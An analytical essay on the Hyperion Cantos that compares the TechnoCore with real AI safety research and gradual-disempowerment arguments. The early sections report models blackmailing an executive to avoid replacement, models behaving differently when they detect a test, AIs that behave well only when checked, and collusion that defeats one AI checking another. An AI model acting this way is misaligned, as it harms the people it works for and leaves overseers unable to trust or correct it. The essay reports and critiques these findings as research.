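The closest real experiments gave language models a chance to stop people from replacing them. Aengus Lynch and colleagues ran the best-known set for the AI company Anthropic and published it as *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They tested 16 models from several companies in simulated offices. In one scenario, the model managed a fictional company's email and had instructions to promote American interests. It could learn from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair.

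The researchers ran the scenario repeatedly and counted how often each model used the affair to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The blackmail stopped when the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals.

One variation comes close to the Stables' dilemma. The model would still be replaced, but the researchers told it that its successor would share its goals. A system that cared only about its goals should then have stepped aside, like the robot in the kitchen. Many models resorted to blackmail anyway, although the rates varied widely.

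That doesn't mean they wanted to live. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories in which a threatened machine fights back, and the email scenario reads like the opening of one. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) similarly attributes the behaviour mainly to text that portrays AIs as evil and bent on self-preservation.

The scenario was also contrived. It put the threat and the means of blackmail side by side and left the model few other ways to protect its goal, as Lynch and colleagues acknowledged. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared research on scheming AIs with the 1970s experiments that claimed to teach apes language. It criticized the AI research for anecdotes, missing control conditions and loose talk about what models "want". The criticism of loose language applies to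 the blackmail tests, but the one about controls doesn't apply very well, because the tests varied the threat and the goal separately.

Lynch's team asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. This is evidence against the idea that the models were only playing along with an obvious test, though a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives its choices.

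Newer models do much better. Anthropic reported in 2026 that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. But the test has been public since 2025, and models have become better at spotting tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise evaluations, it behaved worse in some cases. A score of zero is therefore good evidence of how a model behaves in this test, but weaker evidence of how it would behave in situations nobody has written a test for.

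*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the underlying worry the "agentic insider threat", meaning an AI that picked up a slightly wrong goal in training, behaves well whenever people check it, and goes wrong in some new situation. Councillor Albedo would fit this description, having spent his career giving useful forecasts. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can catch such a system, but this follows only from defining the threat as one that passes the tests. The blackmail experiments did catch bad behaviour in advance, in models that companies were already selling as safe.

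### Conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, examines what can go wrong when many AIs interact. AIs with different goals may end up in conflict, even when all of them would do better by cooperating. One concern is that rival armies' AI systems could react to each other faster than any human can intervene. Such a conflict may harm people who have no stake in it.

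But people can also suffer when AIs cooperate too well. Buyers rely on sellers to compete, and Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high in a simulated market without exchanging messages. Collusion would also undermine the popular safety measure of having one AI check another's work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face that July.

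The Core's factions kill one another's cybrids and fight over the future of the galaxy, yet for centuries none of them tells the public where the Core is or what it does with travellers' brains. The Stables benefit from that secret as much as the Volatiles do, so the Hegemony could not have relied on the factions to expose each other.

### Would a united Core be safer for humans?

What happened to people in the Web would depend on which faction united the Core. Under the Volatiles, they would all die. The Ultimates would protect them for as long as the project needed them, which Johnny's account suggests won't be much longer. Under the Stables, life would probably carry on as before, with convenient travel and good forecasts, and people wouldn't know that the Core was running on their minds. Given the choice, many citizens might prefer that to a war.

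The split helps humanity by delaying the Volatiles, who can't act while the Ultimates side with the Stables. It also gives Ummon's group a reason to tell Gladstone about the danger, which a united Core would not have had. Ummon later lets Severn learn where the Core is, which gives Gladstone a target.

But the informants offer Gladstone only a choice between certain extermination and the Hyperion variable, which Ummon himself says means warfare and slaughter. They don't offer to stop using people's brains, or to fight the other factions without involving humans. The Stables need the Ultimate Intelligence to fail, and they are prepared to sacrifice human lives to make that happen.

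The warnings are also useful only because Gladstone can act on them. Her forces can still destroy the farcasters, whatever the consequences. If the Core had controlled that decision as well, even a full warning from a friendly faction would have made no difference.

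## What is the Ultimate Intelligence?

The Ultimate Intelligence, or UI, is a mind that would know everything in the universe and predict everything that will happen in it. Its godlike power would come mostly from this foresight, because nobody could surprise it.

The idea of such a mind is older than computers. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of every particle and every force acting on it, and could work out the whole future from them. Laplace used this intellect to make a point about physics, while the Core is trying to build one.

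### What does 98.9995 per cent mean?

According to Shmoop, the Core can already predict 98.9995 per cent of human events up to two centuries ahead, so the Ultimate Intelligence only has to predict the remaining 1.0005 per cent. How close this is to omniscience depends on what counts as an event.

Most of what happens is easy to predict. Somebody who forecast "no new war today" every day for a century in which a hundred wars broke out would be right 99.7 per cent of the time and still miss every war. A small error rate can also mean a huge number of errors. If each of the Web's 150 billion people does ten things a day worth forecasting, an error rate of 1 per cent means the Core gets about 15 billion of them wrong every day.

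Errors accumulate when one event depends on another. Suppose a revolution requires a chain of 69 decisions, and the Core has a 98.9995 per cent chance of predicting each one if it got the earlier ones right. Its chance of predicting the whole chain is 0.989995 to the power of 69, which is almost exactly a half.

The Core's figure may already allow for this, if it counts only the outcome at the end of the two centuries. That would be far more impressive but much harder to believe, because a tiny error in the starting data keeps growing in a chaotic system. If errors doubled every ten years, they would be about a million times larger after two hundred, and the Core would need starting data twice as precise to see one more decade ahead. In *Dan Simmons*, a 1997 Locus interview, Simmons quoted a saying that ecology is more complicated than we can ever think, and called this the essence of chaos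 mathematics.

The four decimal places are suspicious too. To measure a success rate near 99 per cent that precisely, the Core would have to check roughly 40 billion separate forecasts. It could check that many forecasts about commuters, but there have never been 40 billion wars or elections. The figure therefore makes most sense for small, everyday events, and the Core might predict those very well but still predict history poorly.

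Foresight Institute's *Visualizing the Cosmic All* describes an older fictional superintelligence that did predict everyday events. In E. E. Smith's Lensman novels, a race called the Arisians could foresee a man sitting in a barber's chair and a kitten jumping, five years in advance. The essay treats prediction as essential to intelligence, as the Core does.

### Why the planet Hyperion doesn't fit

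Hyperion is the largest thing the Core can't predict. The most likely reason is the Time Tombs, which come from the future. A forecaster normally reasons from causes to later effects, but some of the causes on Hyperion lie in the future, so even perfect data about the present would leave them out.

The Core can't ignore Hyperion, because events there affect everywhere else, and the Hegemony is about to fight a war over the planet. To predict what will come out of the Tombs, the Core would also need to know how a conflict in the far future ends. But Webb says the outcome of that conflict depends on who controls the variables on Hyperion, so the Core can't predict either one without first predicting the other.

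The finished UI has sent information back to the Core, which ought to help. But Webb notes that several futures are still possible when the story opens. A message from one of them therefore shows only that this future is possible.

### A poet and a planet

The Core needs a good model of a person to predict people, and it builds its models at full size. The copy of Old Earth and the revived poets apparently let it study how a human mind works in the surroundings that formed it.

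Poets make a hard test because they are supposed to come up with things nobody expected. Keats is an especially awkward choice because he thought great writers could do without complete knowledge. In a letter of 1817 he praised what he called negative capability, the ability to remain in "uncertainties, mysteries, doubts, without any irritable reaching after fact and reason". Through the UI project, the Core is reaching after fact on a vast scale, and it is studying Keats to complete its knowledge.

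### The war between future gods

In *The Fall of Hyperion*, Ummon tells Lamia and Johnny that the Core will succeed in building its god, but that this god will have a rival. Another Ultimate Intelligence will evolve from humanity without anybody building it. Webb describes it as a "triune god", like the Christian Trinity, made up of Intellect, Empathy and the Void Which Binds. The two gods go to war. Empathy does not want to fight and flees into the past.

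The machine side sends the Shrike after it. The AIs created the Shrike, which Webb calls the "Avatar of Pain", by searching the worst nightmares of billions of people. The agony of the thousands on the Shrike's tree serves as a broadcast. A being made of empathy shouldn't be able to ignore so much suffering, and will have to come out of hiding.

The Keats cybrids are also part of this plan. According to Webb, the Stables designed them as bodies to trap Empathy, combining a human consciousness with an artificial imagination that can span space and time. But both cybrids prefer being human to being gods. It's odd that the Stables would set this trap, since they dread the machine god that would benefit from it. Perhaps they hoped to bargain with Empathy, or to use it against the UI.

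It is stranger still that the machine god hunts for Empathy at all, since Empathy's desertion has just cost its enemy a third of its strength. The machine god may fear what Empathy could do to human history while it's loose in the past, or it may want to catch Empathy inside a human body, where it would be weakest. Either motive would explain the Shrike, and either would mean that the machine god isn't sure of winning.

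The machine god can't be sure of predicting the human god if the other is anything like its equal. Suppose each god shows heads or tails, and the machine god wins if the coins match, while the human god wins if they differ. If each knew in advance what the other would show, the machine god would choose the same side and the human god would choose the opposite one, but they can't both succeed. So at least one of them must sometimes be wrong. The physicist David Wolpert proved more general results of this kind in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), and they hold even in a universe without chaos or quantum randomness. The Core could therefore remove every uncertainty on Hyperion and still not get a god that predicts everything, as long as a second god exists.

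The Shrike also does things that don't fit its role as a lure. Webb explains this by adding a third party, the Ousters, who interfere from the future on humanity's side. They create the Time Tombs, which change the Shrike's behavior, and they train Sol Weintraub's daughter Rachel to travel back in time with the Shrike as its keeper.

In Rachel's own story, the Shrike behaves well. For years a voice in Sol's dreams has ordered him to take her to Hyperion as a burnt offering, as God ordered Abraham to sacrifice Isaac. Sol refuses because he thinks a god who demands this no longer deserves obedience. Then the voice asks whether he could offer her "out of love, if not obedience". He hands the baby to the Shrike, and the adult Rachel walks out of the Tombs carrying her infant self, who now ages normally. Marszalski (2015), in *Humanity's Transhuman Future and the Ethics of the Other*, reads this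 as an act of trust in something utterly alien. He also connects the demand for a sacrifice with the UI project, though a voice that asks for love sounds more like the human god.

### What the later novels change

*The Fall of Hyperion* gives Ummon's story some independent support. After the farcasters go down, an unknown power inside the Void Which Binds cuts off humanity's faster-than-light messages, and a reader of the first two books would take it for the human god. But the last two novels put other beings in the Void who could have cut off the messages.

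Simmons warned of such changes. He told Locus that the sequel had shown some details in *Hyperion* to be "not as first perceived", and that *The Rise of Endymion* would revise more of them by "finally getting a clear perspective" on the three earlier books.

The clearest case is Old Earth; Palmer (1999) points out in *Galactic Empires and the Contemporary Extravaganza* that the planet the Core seemed to have copied is the original, which somebody had hidden. The Void Which Binds becomes a medium that many kinds of mind can use, and no longer looks like one part of a single god. The Shrike leaves the area around the Tombs and protects Aenea from the Core's assassins, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is a machine for torturing Empathy out of hiding.

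The war of the gods mostly disappears from the story. Ummon was an unreliable witness, so perhaps it was never going to happen as he described. A fan theory on TV Tropes tries to account for the war by treating the two gods as one. In this theory, the Core's UI eventually becomes the Intellect of the human god, which then arranges past events to ensure its own birth. The theory is ingenious and fits the hope in the later books that humans and AIs might live together. But it is a guess, and it requires the human god to have steered nearly every major event in four novels.

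### Keats, Teilhard and Good

In another interview, BookPage's *Dan Simmons* (1997), Simmons said he admired Keats's theme of one race of gods giving way to another. He may also have taken the difference between his two gods from Keats's poems. In "Hyperion", Apollo becomes a god by learning: "Knowledge enormous makes a God of me". In "The Fall of Hyperion", the goddess Moneta, whose name Simmons gives to the adult Rachel, tells the poet that only "those to whom the miseries of the world / Are misery" can reach her altar. The first line would suit the Core's UI, and the second Empathy.

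Keats's "Hyperion" begins after its only set of heirs has won, but the two heirs in Simmons's novels are still fighting. They fight through time, so people living long before either god exists can affect the result. Acceptance, which Oceanus recommends, is therefore a much worse policy for these people than it was for the Titans.

The human god draws more on the ideas of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955. The Vatican stopped him from publishing his theological works during his lifetime. He believed that evolution produces ever more complex and conscious beings, and that their minds will finally converge in what he called the Omega Point. Saunders's 2026 blog post *AIPolitics 17.5* defines this as "a state of unified divine awareness". Simmons makes the influence obvious through his priest Paul Duré, a follower of Teilhard who takes the name Teilhard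 when he becomes pope.

Saunders reads the Core as pursuing its own Omega Point by computation. The comparison fits the scale of the ambition but leaves out love, which Teilhard thought would hold minds together at the Omega Point. Teilhard also insisted that those minds would stay distinct persons, whereas Ummon expects the UI to eat him. The version of the Omega Point that the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) is a closer match. In it, life at the end of the universe has stored everything that can be known. There is no evidence that Simmons had read the book.

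Teilhard expected a single Omega Point, which Simmons splits into two enemies. Simmons keeps Teilhard's belief that Omega in some sense already exists and draws the present towards it. In the novels this pull becomes time travel, and the machine god uses a steel tree to exert it.

The mathematician I. J. Good is the most likely source for the idea of machines that design their own successors, though Simmons could easily have picked it up from other science fiction. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

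Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Simmons's AIs left human control long ago, and they now face the same problem because they can't control their successor either. Good's argument suggests that each improvement should speed up the next, but the Core has been clever for centuries and still hasn't finished the Ultimate Intelligence. The Stables' delays may account for some of the slow progress. Good's machine also only has to outthink people, which is far easier than predicting the universe.

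Simmons quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, at the start of *The Fall of Hyperion*. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener asked, "Can God play a significant game with his own creature?" He was thinking of a draughts program that learned to beat the man who wrote it. The game is significant if the creator can lose to its creation, and in the novels both humans and the AIs play it.

### Built and evolved gods

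Ummon's story contrasts a god that AIs build with a god that evolves, but Simmons weakens this contrast by also describing the AIs as living things. Palmer notes that in the second novel, *The Fall of Hyperion*, Simmons already asks readers to stop picturing the Core as a city, which people construct, and to think of it as something organic. According to TV Tropes, AIs in the last novel have evolved through competition and predation, much as animals did. Marszalski quotes Aenea grouping humans, Ousters and AIs as three races that are all "orphans in the storm". Simmons told BookPage that artificial life interested him more than intelligence alone, and that he imagined "a new, evolving life form arising within our datasphere".

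Real AI systems don't belong entirely to either side. Engineers choose a neural network's general structure and training data, but the training process sets its billions of internal values. Saunders notes that people at the AI company Anthropic describe such systems as grown rather than engineered, and that Pope Leo XIV calls AI "cultivated, not built" in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026).

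Evolving doesn't make a creature kind, either. Evolution produced mothers who feed their young, and also wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive. Whether a creature is kind depends on which behaviour helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. A designer who wanted a compassionate machine and knew how to make one could do better than evolution, because evolution has no aims. The Core's UI lacks empathy because the Core left it out, and that would still be true if the Core had bred the UI instead of building it.

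### Why should intelligence without empathy lose?

Simmons suggests that a mind without empathy can't understand people who have it, and so can't predict them. The plot provides some evidence for this. The Keats cybrids turn down godhood, and Sol gives up his daughter only when the voice stops commanding him.

But the Shrike is evidence against it. Whoever designed the tree of pain knew exactly how Empathy would respond to suffering. Psychologists distinguish between working out what somebody feels and sharing the feeling, and torturers and con artists need only the first. A Core that predicts nearly every human event must already be extremely good at working out what people feel, and it doesn't need to share those feelings to win a war.

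The last two novels offer a different, physical reason why the machine god would lose. Aenea teaches that love is a fundamental force of the universe, and the Void Which Binds carries empathy between minds. *Evolving Humanity and Mystical Empathy in Dan Simmons's Hyperion Cantos* (2025), a conference paper, describes this as a universal force that people experience mystically across space. A god that can't use this force would be at a disadvantage. But the explanation works only because Simmons made love part of the laws of nature, so it gives readers no reason to expect the same outcome in a universe where love isn't a force.

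The story's best reason for an Ultimate Intelligence to have empathy doesn't depend on special physics. A mind that nobody can trust will have trouble finding allies, however clever it is, and fear of the machine god has driven Ummon's group, the Stables, to help the humans. But this is an argument for being trustworthy, and empathy is only one way to achieve that. If the machine god could make the Stables a promise that they knew it would keep, they would have much less reason to fight it, even if it felt nothing for them. The human god has empathy and still loses an ally, because the part of it called Empathy flees the war.

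## How does humanity come to depend on the TechnoCore, and what does it cost to stop?

Citizens of the Web trust the Core because for centuries it has given them what they wanted. Most use its services by choice. They take a job on another planet or get an implant because it makes sense at the time, and each choice makes the Core a little harder to do without. By the time Gladstone learns that the Core is her enemy, the only way she can see to stop it is to cut every world off from the others.

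### How dependence builds up

According to EBSCO's reference article *The Hyperion Cantos*, the Core operates the portals and also the fatlines, which carry faster-than-light messages. So the Hegemony can't even recall a fleet quickly without using the Core's system.

Dependence on the Core takes at least four forms, and people get something they want from each:

| Form of dependence | What people gain | What they lose | What the Core gains |
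|---|---|---|---|
| Travel by farcaster | Other planets within walking distance | Regular passenger ships, and any pressure to learn how portals work | A home in the network and the use of travellers' brains |
| Homes and trade spread over several worlds | A job under one sun and a bedroom under another | Households and towns that can manage alone | Users who can't afford to close a portal |
| Implants linked to the datasphere | Almost any fact, at once | The ability to cope without a constant supply of data | A likely view into private life |
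| Government by forecast | Warning of events up to two centuries ahead | Practice in judging threats for themselves | A say in where the fleets go |

Nobody in the novel proves that the Core watches private citizens, but it presumably can. Even Severn, a guest at a party early in the story, can look up a woman he has just met and, in Krekeler's summary, find out everything about who she really is. Gladstone thinks the Core can watch people, since she goes to a remote planet when she wants to talk without it listening.

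These forms of dependence also reinforce each other. Instant travel draws passengers away from ships, and once hardly anyone goes by ship, a family with rooms on six planets has no other way to get between them. A world that can import its food through a portal has less reason to grow any. The government then has to keep the portals open no matter what, which makes it more eager for the Core's forecasts.

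The Ousters show that humans can live without the TechnoCore. They refuse to step through a farcaster even to negotiate, and when Gladstone wants to meet them, they offer to keep one portal open so that she can come to them. But they live in deep space and have altered their bodies to do it, which few farcaster users would want to do. They were also getting away from the Hegemony, so refusing farcasters only partly explains why they live this way. The islanders of Maui-Covenant tried to stay out of the Web without leaving their planet, and the Hegemony's military crushed them. Even at the start, then, a single world could suffer badly at the hands of other humans for staying out of the Web.

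### The false Ouster invasion

*The Fall of Hyperion* opens with guests at a government party applauding an armada on its way to defend Hyperion from the Ousters. The battle goes badly, and the admiral in command asks for two hundred more ships, which would put two-thirds of the Hegemony's fleet in one star system. Gladstone agrees after her officers assure her they can finish the war within a week.

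Then enemy fleets attack the Web at a dozen points. Everybody assumes the attackers are Ousters, although the Hegemony had believed that the other Ouster fleets were far away. Gladstone wants to defend all nine of the worlds in the first wave's path. William Ajunta Lee, a newly promoted admiral, advises her to abandon them, blow up the singularity spheres that connect their portals to the Web, and save her ships for the second wave. She reluctantly gives the order.

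The attackers burn the world of Heaven's Gate and destroy God's Grove, a forest planet whose religious order thought the Ousters had promised to leave it alone. While most of the fleet is in the wrong place, Councillor Albedo tells Gladstone that the Core can supply a huge version of the deathwand, a weapon Hegemony officers carry, powerful enough to kill all the Ousters. It would also kill any humans within range, so the Core proposes to move billions of people into the ancient labyrinths, where the rock would protect them.

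The people in the labyrinths would become captives, and the Core means to go on using their neurons. The plan is clever because the Core wouldn't have to round anybody up; frightened people would queue at the portals to get in. Gladstone expects the Core to keep only a few million, so it would have no use for most of the billions who took shelter there.

Every part of the deception relies on a Core service that people had come to depend on. The Hegemony used the Core's forecasts to help decide where to send its fleets, the fleets reached Hyperion through the Core's portals, and only those portals could move billions of people underground before the next attack. The Hegemony's own information had been more accurate than the Core's. When the Consul goes to negotiate with the Ousters, they tell him that their other fleets have always been where the Hegemony had thought they were. They want Hyperion,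 but they didn't attack Heaven's Gate or God's Grove.

The Ousters have reason to say this whether or not it is true, but Admiral Lee reports that his people recovered an Ouster body from the invading fleet and that it destroyed itself when they tried to examine it, as a cybrid's body does. Gladstone keeps this to herself for a while. She tells the thirty-eight people in her War Room that they will demonstrate the Core's weapon at Hyperion, and she gives the planet three hours to take cover. Privately, she tells General Morpurgo that she means to set the weapon off where it can't hurt anyone.

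### What Gladstone knew, and what else she could have done

Before the first attack on the Web, Gladstone already expected something terrible. The Stables had warned her, and she tells Severn that she sees two possible futures, a war that kills millions or a peace that ends with no humans. According to Krekeler, she already knew that she would betray a hundred and fifty billion people and believed that this would save humanity.

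By the end, Gladstone had good evidence that the Core was behind the invasion. The Ousters' denial, the body and Albedo's eagerness to get people into the labyrinths all supported that conclusion, independently of Severn. But only Severn's dream showed where the Core was, and her plan to stop the invasion depended on that location. If the Core's machines had been on some planet after all, she would have wrecked the Web without stopping the enemy fleets.

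Even if the dream was wrong about where the Core was, she would still have deprived it of its captives, because nobody could have moved billions of people into the labyrinths in time without portals.

Comparing the possible death tolls also supports her decision, perhaps suspiciously well. Suppose closing the portals kills ten million people, and leaving them open kills all 150 billion if the dream is true. Then she should close them if she thinks the dream has more than a 1 in 15,000 chance of being true. Even if closing them killed a billion, anything above a 1 in 150 chance would be enough. But the same reasoning would justify acting on almost any sufficiently frightening dream, and this one came from an AI with its own reasons for wanting the other factions defeated. The self-destroying body matters more than the arithmetic, because the Stables couldn't easily have invented it.

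Gladstone's other options were all poor. She could have accepted the weapon and exterminated the Ousters, but they hadn't attacked the Web, and she would have delivered her own citizens to the Core. She could also have kept destroying portals one threatened system at a time, as Lee had advised for the first nine. That would have spared most of the Web for a while, but it would have left the Core in control of the rest and able to choose where to attack next.

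Threatening the Core looks more promising. If it lived in the network, Gladstone could have demanded that it call off the fleets or lose its home. But the threat would have revealed that she knew where the Core was. The Core could then have tried to kill her or protect the spheres, and it had already stopped Severn from reaching her in person. It could also have agreed to her terms and broken them a year later.

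Gladstone announced in a speech to the whole Web that the Core was the enemy and lived in the farcasters, and then her forces closed them. She might fairly regret not giving a longer warning. A day's notice would have let parents get home to their children, but it would also have given the Core a day to respond while its fleets went on burning worlds.

### What it cost

Her forces shut down the 73 million portals by blowing up the 263 singularity spheres that connected them, each serving about 280,000 portals on average. Morpurgo, who had taken the Core's weapon aboard a warship, set it off between two portals as the network collapsed. He, his son and three others disappeared with it, and nobody ever learned what the explosion did.

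Besides the travellers caught in transit, millions of people died in homes, some of them on mountaintops, that they could enter or leave only by farcaster. Hundreds of thousands went insane when the flow of data stopped. Hundreds of warships were weeks or months from anywhere, and their crews faced years of time-debt to get home. People rioted on some worlds and celebrated on others. On the capital, Tau Ceti Center, Gladstone gave herself up to a mob, which killed her.

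Someone who had gone to work on another planet that morning couldn't get back to their children for eleven years, and only then if they found a ship. The fatlines soon failed as well, so they couldn't send a message to explain.

Hyperion, which had never joined the Web, seems to have fared rather well, even though it had just been a battlefield. Five and a half months later, it had dirigible flights, a farewell banquet for the Consul and a likely candidate for mayor of its largest city, and Ousters were shopping in town. This suggests that much of the disaster came from the way the Web's citizens had arranged their lives, though the comparison is imperfect because the novel shows more of Hyperion than of other worlds.

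### Why leaving was cheap early and ruinous late

When a farcaster first opens on a planet, the people there would miss a few holidays if it closed. Once they work on the other side, they would lose their income, and if their child's nursery is there too, they could lose the child.

The network also becomes more useful as it grows. With ten connected worlds, people can travel between 45 pairs of planets, and with 263 they can travel between 34,453. A world that leaves by itself loses its links to all the others, so each new member makes leaving harder for the existing ones.

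Meanwhile, the alternatives decay. A shipping company that kept enough idle liners to replace the farcasters would be paying for protection against something that hadn't happened in centuries, and its competitors would drive it out of business. A family could sensibly decide against keeping a spare house for the same reason. Only the Hegemony could have paid for ships, food stores and training on the scale required, and it took advice on future dangers from the Core.

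*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to real systems. It points out that an organisation can have the legal right and the physical means to switch off an AI and still find it very hard to do so, because it has nothing to replace the AI with. As remedies, it suggests independent fallback systems, people who keep the old skills, and rehearsed procedures for changing over.

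The Hegemony could have used all of these. A building code that required every room to have a way out on foot, and every house to have somewhere to walk to, would have saved many of the millions who died at home. Closing all the portals for one day a year would have been unpopular, but it would have revealed which hospitals ran out of medicine and which people couldn't cope without the datasphere. Gladstone would then have known what her order would do, and fewer people would have died from it.

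### *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the best-known argument that real societies could lose control to AI a little at a time, without any AI seizing power. It has six steps:

1. People live within large systems such as economies, cultures and states. These serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
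2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought in order to function.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
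5. The drift spreads. Economic power buys influence over politics and culture, which can then bring more economic power.
6. If this goes far enough, people permanently lose the ability to change course, and may no longer be able to secure even what they need to survive.

The second step is the most original. A government that relies on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars has to keep them reasonably healthy and willing, whatever its leaders think of them. People seldom notice this protection because no state has ever managed without its citizens. If a state no longer needed them, they would still have the vote, at least formally, but their strikes would no longer stop anything.

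The sixth step needs the most support. It is easy to see how most people could lose influence, but much harder to see how everyone could, including the people who own the AI companies and command the armies.

### The main objections

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, presses this last point. The notes argue that people who lose their wages could still own capital and have AI invest it for them, so the income from an automated economy would go to human owners. Since only a small fraction of people own much capital, this is a reason to expect extreme inequality. The notes therefore treat the convincing versions of the scenario as ones in which either a few humans take power or AI is misaligned, meaning it doesn't want what its owners want. They guess that humans losing all control even though the technical alignment problem is solved is about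 ten times less likely than either.

Owning things may protect people less than this suggests. Someone who loses her savings can earn more if she is able to work, but a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry. A population that lives on investments depends entirely on the state to enforce its claims. Even valid ownership may not be enough. When the farcasters closed, the owner of a house with rooms on thirty-six worlds still had legal title to every room but could no longer walk from one world to another.

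The notes also suggest waiting, because if the danger arrives gradually, people will understand it better once it starts and can use AI to help them respond. This is sensible if the problem stays equally easy to fix, but less so if fixing it gets harder every year, as it did in the Web, because the evidence of danger and the difficulty of acting on it grow together. To their credit, the notes end with the strongest case they can make for the other side and acknowledge that it is more convincing than expected.

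Another objection is that AIs would have to work together against humans and probably won't. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) expects American and Chinese AIs to collude very little and checks and balances to last. That would be a strong reply to a theory about an AI conspiracy, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a conspiracy. If every company replaces its staff with AI to keep up with its rivals, workers lose their bargaining power even if the companies and their AIs never cooperate with each other.

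Even loyal AI advisers who warned people might be unable to negotiate a better arrangement. In a discussion titled *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one of the paper's authors said that a fully loyal AI for every person might not solve problems that require everyone to act together. He wasn't certain, and said it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everybody gets smarter. Brilliant AI diplomats might help rival states end an arms race, or they might find cleverer ways to make threats.

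Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that the paper includes feedback that makes the trouble worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it down. People who see their position worsening tend to organise, strike, vote or riot. The expectation of powerful AI might therefore cause a social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives. He is surely right that a society would resist before its decline was complete.

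But resistance can fail. Maui-Covenant's islanders resisted early and lost, and by the time the rest of the Web had reason to resist, doing so killed millions. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it is less help in predicting who would win the conflict, especially if the side that wants to slow down depends on AI for its income and news.

### Evidence on reliance from 2026

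*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), is the largest study of real conversations so far. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might leave people with false beliefs, make their moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that ought to express their own values. In some conversations, users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner, including the emojis, and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending it. Some later regretted sending Claude's words, saying things like "it wasn't me".

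Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But if each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had one conversation a week and the same rate applied, there might be up to 800,000 such conversations every week.

In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations higher than average, much as people in the novels would have rated farcasters highly. These high ratings are perhaps the study's most useful finding about dependence, because a company that trains its assistant to please people in the short run may get no signal that anything is wrong.

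Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so an independent replication would be valuable. The study also measures something narrower than dependence. Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as harmful in itself, such as when people who have GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. By their definition, a citizen of the Web may be fine without knowing how to fly a starship, but her false belief about what happens to her brain in a farcaster doorway is a problem.

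Other researchers have tested the loss of skill directly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of randomised trials, which, unlike surveys, can show whether AI help causes a change. People persisted less and did worse on their own after having help. The paper presents this as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. The finding supports one part of that argument, that people may lose abilities they would need to take a job back, but it is far from showing that a country could become unable to run its own ports.

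The evidence for that larger claim is mostly expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, and one anonymous participant wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing" and is extremely hard to reverse once institutions adopt it. That describes the Web very well, but it is one person's judgement.

### Hostile plans and ordinary incentives

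The Core deceives people by staging an invasion, blaming somebody else, intercepting a witness and offering a rescue that is really a trap. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any such deception, even if every AI did what its owner asked, because of what companies and governments have reason to ask for.

Without the Core's deception, there would be no invasion or labyrinth plan, and Gladstone would have no reason to close the farcasters. But closing them would do just as much harm. If a faulty part had shut down the whole network, it would have trapped the same people in the same rooms. The novel's account of the harm caused by losing the farcasters is therefore relevant to the paper, even though the Core's role as villain is not.

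The TechnoCore is easier to stop in some ways because it is an identifiable enemy. Once Gladstone knows who is attacking, she can tell everyone, and most of them have an obvious interest in resisting. She also has 263 targets. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, no single machine would be responsible, and many people would profit from the systems that others wanted to stop.

The two stories also differ over whether anybody still needs humans. In the paper, people lose influence because the economy and the state can manage without them. The Core does need human brains, but this gives the Web's citizens no influence because they don't know about it. Workers can bargain because they can refuse to work and their employer knows it. If citizens had known what the farcasters did, they could have cut off the Core's supply of neurons by refusing to travel through them, at least until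 the Core found another source.

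## What do the Endymion novels change about the use of human minds?

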